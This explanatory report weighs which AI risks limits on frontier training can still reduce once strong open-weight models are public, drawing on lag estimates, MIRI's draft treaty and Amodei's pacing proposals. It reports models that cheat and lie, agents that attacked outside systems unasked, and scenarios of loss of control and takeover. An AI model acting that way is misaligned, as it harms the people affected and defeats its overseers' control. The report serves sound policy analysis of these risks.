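# Which AI risks limits on frontier training still reduce once strong models are public

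## Open-weight models, the frontier and what a training limit would cover

A training limit is an agreed rule that stops or slows the training of AI models beyond a set point. A halt forbids such training, while pacing only slows it, for instance by raising the permitted size on a fixed schedule. People who call for a limit usually mean a limit on the frontier, meaning the strongest AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones.

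Frontier companies are no longer the only ones with strong models. In early November 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify it. Strong models would therefore already be public when an agreement to limit frontier training began, and people who follow the subject closely disagree about which risks it could still reduce.

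### How developers make a model and run it

The models behind chatbots and coding agents are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). During training, the model works through examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science for governments). Anyone with the finished file of weights, the right software and enough chips can run the model.

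Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers train the base model further. They may show it worked examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as code that runs correctly, and penalises bad ones. Post-training has usually needed much less computing than pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of recent gains has come from post-training and from extra computing when models are used.

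Inference is running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. It doesn't change the weights, but many models solve harder problems when they can use more computing to work through more intermediate steps. Developers also build software around models, known as scaffolding, that gives them memory, a web browser and other tools. The same weights can therefore do more next year than they do today, without further training.

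Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, particularly helps developers behind the frontier. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it speeds up the spread of existing frontier capabilities, even from models whose weights are secret.

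### Why a release cannot be undone

After launching a closed model, which users reach only through the company's own interface, a company can watch for abuse, filter requests, ban users, repair a faulty safeguard for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that these measures all depend on control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a safeguard that remains in the published weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it with a little more training.

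Hugging Face or GitHub can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. Motivated people can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

Weights can also get out without a decision to release them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. Estimates of how far public models trail the frontier all assume that frontier weights stay with their developers.

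### How far the public models trail

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Different ways of measuring it give different results.

The best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. For each day, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly ahead of that day's best open-weight model. It recomputed the index many times on resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's own score to be strictly higher, the average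 lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

The four-month figure is probably too short. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. The gap has since narrowed on this index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at five points on 1 September, or a little over four months at the same pace. Mozilla reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks models can complete.

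*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and a simpler rule. It took each open-weight model's score and counted back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score, 337, at the start of September. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, so the date of a count matters almost as much as the method.

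These counts measure how long ago frontier models first reached the level that public models are at now. They don't measure how long public models will need to reach today's best, which is Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 on Raschka's scale.

The lag can almost disappear, depending on the index used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its Intelligence Index at launch, above Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (both 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). That result may understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their makers tune them harder towards public ones. A 2026 count across 17 benchmarks put the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of the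 difference may arise because several testers, to keep their questions secret, run Chinese models through outside hosting firms, and a badly configured host can make a model perform slightly worse. But daily use also suggests a larger lag than public tests do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, even though Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scores higher on the tests they picked.

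Open-weight models lag further behind the closed frontier in computer attack and defence than the general figures show. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that, on a version of Epoch's index built for this field, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI had tested the preceding model, GLM-5.2, in the summer. On 70 short tasks it matched closed models released 4 months before it. On longer simulated attacks, such as a 32-step intrusion into a company network, it got about as far as a model almost 7 months older, though AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI regards the lag as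 time for defenders to prepare. The time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available is also called the adaptation buffer.

AISI thinks the lag is shrinking for cyber, where it measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues think the same of general ability. They divide the history of language models into eras and time how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. It took 8.5 months for models that reason step by step, and 4.8 to 6 months for models that work as agents. But in the count across 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has been wider since. The two findings can both be right, because matching the model that opened an era is easier than matching the current best, since closed companies have released better models in the meantime. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion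 than that open-weight models are about three to seven months behind the closed models on public sale, and further behind on private tests, with no settled trend.

All of these figures understate the distance to the frontier, because the frontier includes models that nobody outside a company can use. Epoch AI lists among the limits of its estimate that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, money or competition. Even the models they do sell have often been finished months before release. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who put the delay for the model behind Claude Fable 5 at about 114 days, assuming that its training ended in mid-February. If the delay for Claude Fable 5.1 was as long, Anthropic reached the level that Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches nearly seven months ago, compared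 with three months by Raschka's count. This estimate is rough because open-weight developers also hold models back, though usually for less time.

### What a training limit could forbid

Ideally, a limit would apply to what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Proposals therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The most fully worked-out example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for a halt from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they expect that AI far beyond human ability would escape human control.

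The draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who may allow only methods on an approved list. Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. The draft counts all further training of existing models as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP.

These numbers are easier to grasp as time on a small cluster. The draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The model figures below are Epoch AI estimates, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. The times assume the chips run at full speed without a pause, which does not happen in practice.

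| Line or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 1 week |
| Cap on post-training of existing models | 10^23 | 10 weeks |
| Ban on training | 10^24 | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight, 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 years |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight, 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 12 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight, 2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 19 years |
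| GPT-5 (closed, 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 130 years |
| Grok 4 (closed, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 years |

Scher and colleagues thus deliberately set the threshold for MIRI's ban well below the compute used to train models that anyone can already download. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with public weights, but argue that a treaty can still stop people from improving them much.

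The cap on post-training matters because two of the strongest open-weight releases of 2026 needed no new base model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of Kimi K3. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), said that "every gain comes from post-training". A treaty that limited only pre-training would have allowed both. Whether a cap of 10^23 would have stopped them depends on how much compute the two companies used. The cap would still allow small jobs, probably including most of the fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

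A fixed FLOP threshold also weakens over time. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, in a little over two years a developer could match today's DeepSeek-V4-Pro without exceeding the 10^24 FLOP threshold. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets its technical body change the thresholds. It leaves inference on existing models largely unrestricted. Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by being run, rules on training are no longer enough, and controls on use would have to be more invasive.

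A limit of 10^27 FLOP, much higher than MIRI's, would be just above the estimate for Grok 4 and would forbid only the next step up in compute. Placing such a limit precisely is hard because many companies keep the figures for their newest models private. The developer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could legally use a hundred times the compute it used for that model, so developers behind the frontier could keep catching up after the frontier stopped advancing. Under MIRI's limit, they could not legally train even a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, and public models would stay near their level when the treaty took effect, apart from gains through modest post-training and better scaffolding.

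Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for a limit below what the parties already own. The comparison fails in one respect, because a navy can scrap a ship while others watch, but no government can collect every copy of a published file. A training limit, however low it is, therefore applies only to models trained after it takes effect.

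### Sorting harms by what they need

Whether a training limit can reduce a given harm comes down to three questions about the harm.

If people can already do a harmful task with public weights, a limit on frontier training comes too late to prevent it. A cap on post-training may keep the public models from getting much better at the task, but it can do little else. Any assessment of what people can do with those weights has to include what determined users can get from them with more computing at inference, better scaffolding and the safeguards removed, since none of that needs a large training run. Much misuse, meaning deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, is already possible with public weights, though how much is in dispute.

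A training limit can prevent or postpone risks that require capabilities beyond those of public models, but its effect depends on where it is set. Some of these capabilities exist today only in closed models. A limit as low as MIRI's would make it harder for open-weight developers to reach them, whereas a limit only on training beyond today's frontier would not. Either kind of limit could affect capabilities that no model has yet. The main risks that may depend on such capabilities are loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop or correct them, and a research feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems that improve it further.

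Some harms depend on how many copies of a model are running, and so on the supply of chips and the price of inference. A model that can do an accountant's work might put many accountants out of a job if a million copies run, but few if only one does. A limit on training affects these harms only indirectly, by keeping the models that people copy from getting better.

The answer can depend on the scale of the harm. A criminal may be able to break into one company with a public model but need thousands of copies to do damage on a national scale. The answer can also change over time. If the lag between frontier and open-weight models stays the same and no limit stops open-weight developers from catching up, a harm that needs Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026 will be possible with a downloadable model by about the middle of 2027.

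## The case that public weights leave frontier limits with little to do

If people can download a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2 by about the middle of 2027, a limit on frontier training may seem to come too late. The argument, put as a chain, goes like this:

- Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
- Whatever the frontier reaches, other developers reach within months, and some of them publish their weights.
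- Costs keep falling, so each year more people can run a given model and more organisations can train one like it.
- Restrictions at the frontier therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most.
- Governments should therefore help society withstand the harm and leave training alone.

Uren (2026) made most of this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Mythos is a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected companies because it was so good at hacking. Uren called keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has one running on a desktop computer.

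### What it takes to remove a public model

Hardly anyone disputes that a release is permanent, and American policy in 2026 has mostly accommodated that fact. The Trump administration considered sanctioning Chinese makers of open-weight models and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. It backed off for now after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House drew up a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models, but the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported.

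The Republican chairs of two House committees want to go further. In a joint report of 20 November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they warn that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their forecast that removing the models once they are established would take several years and billions of dollars.

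That forecast rests on an analogy with telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying from them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairs write only that replacing AI models "can take months of work". They expect the models to be much harder to find than a radio on a mast, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

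Companies' statements to the investigators also suggest that replacing a model can take months. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It expected to need six months to replace one that was embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer recognised the base model.

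These companies answered Congress's questions, but a criminal with a copy on a private server will not replace it at all, so the claim that nobody can recall a public model holds up well. But people who accept it draw opposite conclusions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, agree that open weights come with "no undo button", so they want developers to show that a model is safe before they publish it. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, see an opening for diplomacy because researchers anywhere can inspect public weights, which could let the United States and China check each other's compliance with a shared standard without having to trust each other. If past releases are permanent, that is a reason to take more care over the next one, unless it will happen whatever governments do.

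### Whether the next models will come anyway

The chairs' report gives an example of how fast other developers catch up. In September 2026, an American frontier developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

But a lag of a few months measures how quickly developers follow a frontier that keeps moving. A company can use it to estimate roughly how much time it gains by withholding a finished model, but a government can't use it to predict what happens if nobody trains the next one. Suppose a capability would reach the frontier in January 2028 and public models six months later. If a limit that binds everyone delays the frontier by two years, public models also reach that capability two years later, in mid-2030. The followers may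 slow down before then, because they learn partly from the leaders. The House chairs themselves found that much of China's apparent progress rests on outputs that its developers harvested from American models.

So the argument also depends on the claim that no limit would bind everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, defend this claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, and that a government can afford even a state-of-the-art training run. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule, and inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training needs fewer chips.

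In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but could work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck.

That is true of running or fine-tuning a model, but less true of the next step at the frontier, which requires a very large cluster of chips. Their case gets stronger over time, though. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need fewer than 4,000 in three years. MIRI's answer is to restrict research into training methods as well. This fits the escalation Narayanan and Kapoor predict, in which controls have to become "increasingly draconian"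 to keep working. Both sides expect a lasting limit to need tightening, but they disagree about whether the danger is great enough to justify it.

Limits on training also do not stop models from getting cheaper to run. According to Mozilla, the price of using the cheapest model of about GPT-4's ability fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. In September 2026, the best model that ran on a single server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that ran on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output in August. Still, the number of people who can use a given public model is likely to keep growing under any training limit.

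### Why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They know that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to catch up, so their argument about misuse depends on defence. They contrast nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation tries to limit how many people and organisations can get powerful AI, for instance through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models. Resilience means making shocks less likely to cause harm and reducing the harm they do cause.

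They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If someone leaks the weights, or finds a much cheaper way to train, the barrier fails for everyone at once, and a society that relied on it will have built few other defenses. Nonproliferation also makes many products depend on a few models, so one flaw exposes them all, as when computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft (2026) makes a similar point about "single points of failure" in an open letter defending open-weight models.

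They argue that safeguards inside the model cannot fill the gap because harm depends on context that the model lacks. A persuasive email could be for a marketing campaign or a fraud, and a model asked to write one can't distinguish the two. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whichever model wrote the message, including one downloaded years ago. For biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

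Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many policies that would help under any view of AI, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They are more cautious about others, including promoting open model releases and making strong AI widely available for defence. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend them only while being ready to change course.

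The 2026 essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor demand strong justification for emergency measures that act on predicted harms, burden companies for what others do with their tools, and bypass the usual lawmaking. They note that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear of criminals, then gave up, and that encryption later made online banking possible. They also point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws better than people can, and that defenders benefited because anyone could use them. They acknowledge that for a while, 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline.

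They concede that governments have so far done little of this work, which is a practical weakness in their proposal. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think American politics has made all three difficult. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) partly blames restrictions, arguing that they draw money and attention away from defence, and notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency for 2027. But nothing shows that the agency would have kept the money if officials had worried less about access to Mythos. A training limit mainly costs AI companies, so a government could impose one and also pay for better defences, if it can find the political attention for both.

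Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about concentrated power applies more to a low cap than to a high one. A cap just above today's frontier would spread power out, since followers could still catch up, while a cap as low as MIRI's would lock in the lead of today's closed models. But the low cap would also do more to keep public models from improving.

### The assumption about which risks matter

Governments will struggle to keep existing capabilities from determined people because released weights can't be recalled, other developers quickly catch up with the frontier, and computing is cheap. But limits on frontier training would achieve little only if the risks that matter are the ones public models already pose.

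People who argue that limits come too late often leave this assumption unstated. Uren writes about hacking, where the assumption is at least plausible because much ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, also writes about cyberattacks, and argues that restrictions mostly hurt defenders because attackers already have open-weight models a few months behind the best. Neither argument covers a danger that appears only in more capable systems.

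Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation looks like an appealing approach, "possibly even a necessary one". They reject it because they consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the matter.

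If every frontier capability becomes public within months, the argument doesn't need the assumption for misuse, provided a few months' delay is worth little. It still needs the assumption for loss of control, because a system that its own developer can't control could do its damage before anyone publishes an equally capable one.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also described what would prove them wrong. In November 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. The article defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy such AI within a decade. A footnote quotes them admitting that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes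 to improve itself, although they expect the need for real-world data and testing to slow that process. The *AI 2027* group disagrees. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they predicted that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years and overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what it can't do.

Other evidence could settle the matter sooner. On misuse, the assumption gains support if attackers using public models with good scaffolding and no safeguards can do nearly everything that attackers with frontier models can, and loses support if some grave attack requires a stronger model. Evidence that the worst harms come from the number of running copies would also support it. For loss of control, the relevant evidence is whether dangerous behaviour grows with capability or older, weaker systems are just as hard to contain.

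The research feedback loop may be the hardest test of this case. If people could start one with public weights and rented chips, a limit on training new frontier models would not prevent it. If it takes frontier models and a frontier company's computing power, the limit would apply where the danger is, as danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*.

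## The case that the gravest risks lie beyond the public models

Most people who want to halt or pace frontier training accept that released weights cannot be recalled. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about which dangers matter most. They think the worst dangers require capabilities that no downloadable model has yet, so governments still have time to prevent them.

### Why MIRI would stop before the next models exist

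Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, care most about whether humanity could recover from a disaster. They expect advanced AI to make large cyberattacks and new biological weapons easier, disrupt economies and help governments oppress people, but they think humanity would probably survive these harms. They are much less confident that it would survive superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence with goals of its own could take power permanently. Humanity might then die out because the AI acted to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of plans that ignored human survival.

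They expect such goals because training does not involve writing a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can read a model's goals from its trillions of weights or set them by hand. Current models already cheat on tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect the harder problems to appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

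They don't claim to know this will happen. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They argue that governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks, for instance in the nuclear industry. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk may be zero, and the survey can't prove them wrong because it only records opinions.

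MIRI's case for stopping early rests on a different uncertainty, which is that nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. Developers could pass that point without noticing, so Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of it. Their treaty also depends on nobody having passed that point yet, because it lets people run existing models as long as they don't modify them heavily. They think rules on training would not be enough once some model is dangerous just to run, or once a model can do much of the work of AI research, because such a model could find better algorithms that make up for the restrictions on chips.

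This condition was easier to meet when they wrote in 2025. They based their thresholds on what models could do with the algorithms of that summer, and warned that the treaty might no longer be enough if governments waited. Developers have since published the weights of much stronger models, so a government that adopted the treaty today would have to check again whether the public models are safe to leave in circulation. Frontier companies also now use unreleased models for much of their own research. Because these models are unpublished, the government could still restrict them, but it would need rules on their use as well as on training.

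### A stop at the frontier without a ban on open weights

danielms, whose post appeared on LessWrong on 24 November 2026, asks for something simpler. The post calls for an end to frontier development and says that this does not require banning open-weight models, data centres or AI in general. Its main worry is a research feedback loop that ends in an AI nobody can contain. Current open-weight models, danielms argues, are too weak to start one, and organisations behind the frontier lack the computing power. The author works at a company that serves open-weight models, and says so at the top. That gives danielms a commercial interest in the conclusion, but MIRI has no such interest and would also leave existing weights in use.

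A stop that bound only the leading companies would not last long, though, because the developers behind them could catch up and then train stronger models themselves, perhaps releasing the weights publicly. A lasting stop would have to bind every developer that reaches the limit. MIRI's low cap would do this, but it would also forbid nearly all large training.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would write a stop of this kind into American law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’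 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", a common term for forced dissolution.

MIRI's treaty bases its limits on counts of computing operations, whereas the bill's depend on what a system can do. Under the bill, a system would count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to MIRI's definition. It would also count if it matched or exceeded human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet this second definition, and models with public weights are especially likely to because anyone can modify them. If the summary is read literally, the bill could make it illegal for Americans to run models that danielms would leave alone, and would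 have the agency supervise the destruction of files that nobody can collect. The sponsors probably don't intend this, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

Roll Call also reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people and to modify their own functions. The agency would have to set a threshold for each ability, since current models can already deceive people to some extent.

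Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of the companies it would restrain support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Washington and Beijing to make a verifiable deal, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach" instead of endorsing the ban.

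### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow frontier AI development but not stop it. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September.

The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because models have become good at helping to build their successors. Amodei calls this recursive self-improvement and fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

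The second is a July 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei thinks they did little damage because they lacked ability, and that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

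If his forecast is right, frontier models will reach that level between March and September 2027. With a lag of three to seven months, public models would follow between mid-2027 and the spring of 2028, unless something slowed them. Anyone with enough chips could then run such a swarm. The forecast is only one man's guess, but it suggests how soon public models could pose a danger they don't pose today.

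Amodei used to think that slowing down made little sense. In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, models were too weak to act coherently in the world or do much to deceive people. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can go wrong in ways worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment.

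Amodei thinks delay becomes more useful as models get stronger, because researchers learn more from them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend, because they fear that nobody will be able to control one of those stronger models. They also doubt that companies can hand alignment over to AI, as some plan to do. Early systems may not be clever enough to solve it, and more capable ones bring more of the risk they are meant to remove.

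### The speed limit and the four other principles

The September essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks already work under supervisors of this kind. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement with authoritarian governments they could verify. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

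Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have.

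The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Because each model helps build the next, a wait after each one slows the whole process. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic will start with 14 days as an experiment, and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

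Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once full recursive self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter, because a company could continue its work with older models during each wait. Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second, he thought slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison, but in either case "You need to stop the car!"

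The speed limit restricts how a company uses a finished model, so a cap on training compute would not include it. It also applies only to models that a company still controls. Once another developer publishes an equally capable model, anyone can use it for AI research the same day. That would matter little if only the frontier companies have enough chips to make use of it.

### What other companies and critics made of it

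Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a voluntary slowdown soon after the first essay appeared, according to *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026). By then, more than 1,000 AI workers were petitioning the American government for regulation. The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also agreed with Amodei the same day, though Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

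The companies that would have to slow down say the next models worry them. Their view carries some weight because they have seen models that nobody else has, but they also stand to gain from a slowdown on their own terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's second essay partly meets this objection by asking for a law that lets states go further and leaves companies fully liable for harm caused by carelessness.

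Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, strongly agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but criticizes Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to do this, and that others copy that too. That might be worth it if Anthropic's safety practices were good enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

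Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei asserts his main premise, that careful work can make the risks "very small", without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts the premise for today's systems, whose safeguards solve most problems in practice apart from the economic and social ones, but he questions whether the same care will be enough for superintelligence.

### How long, how strict, and whether research must stop too

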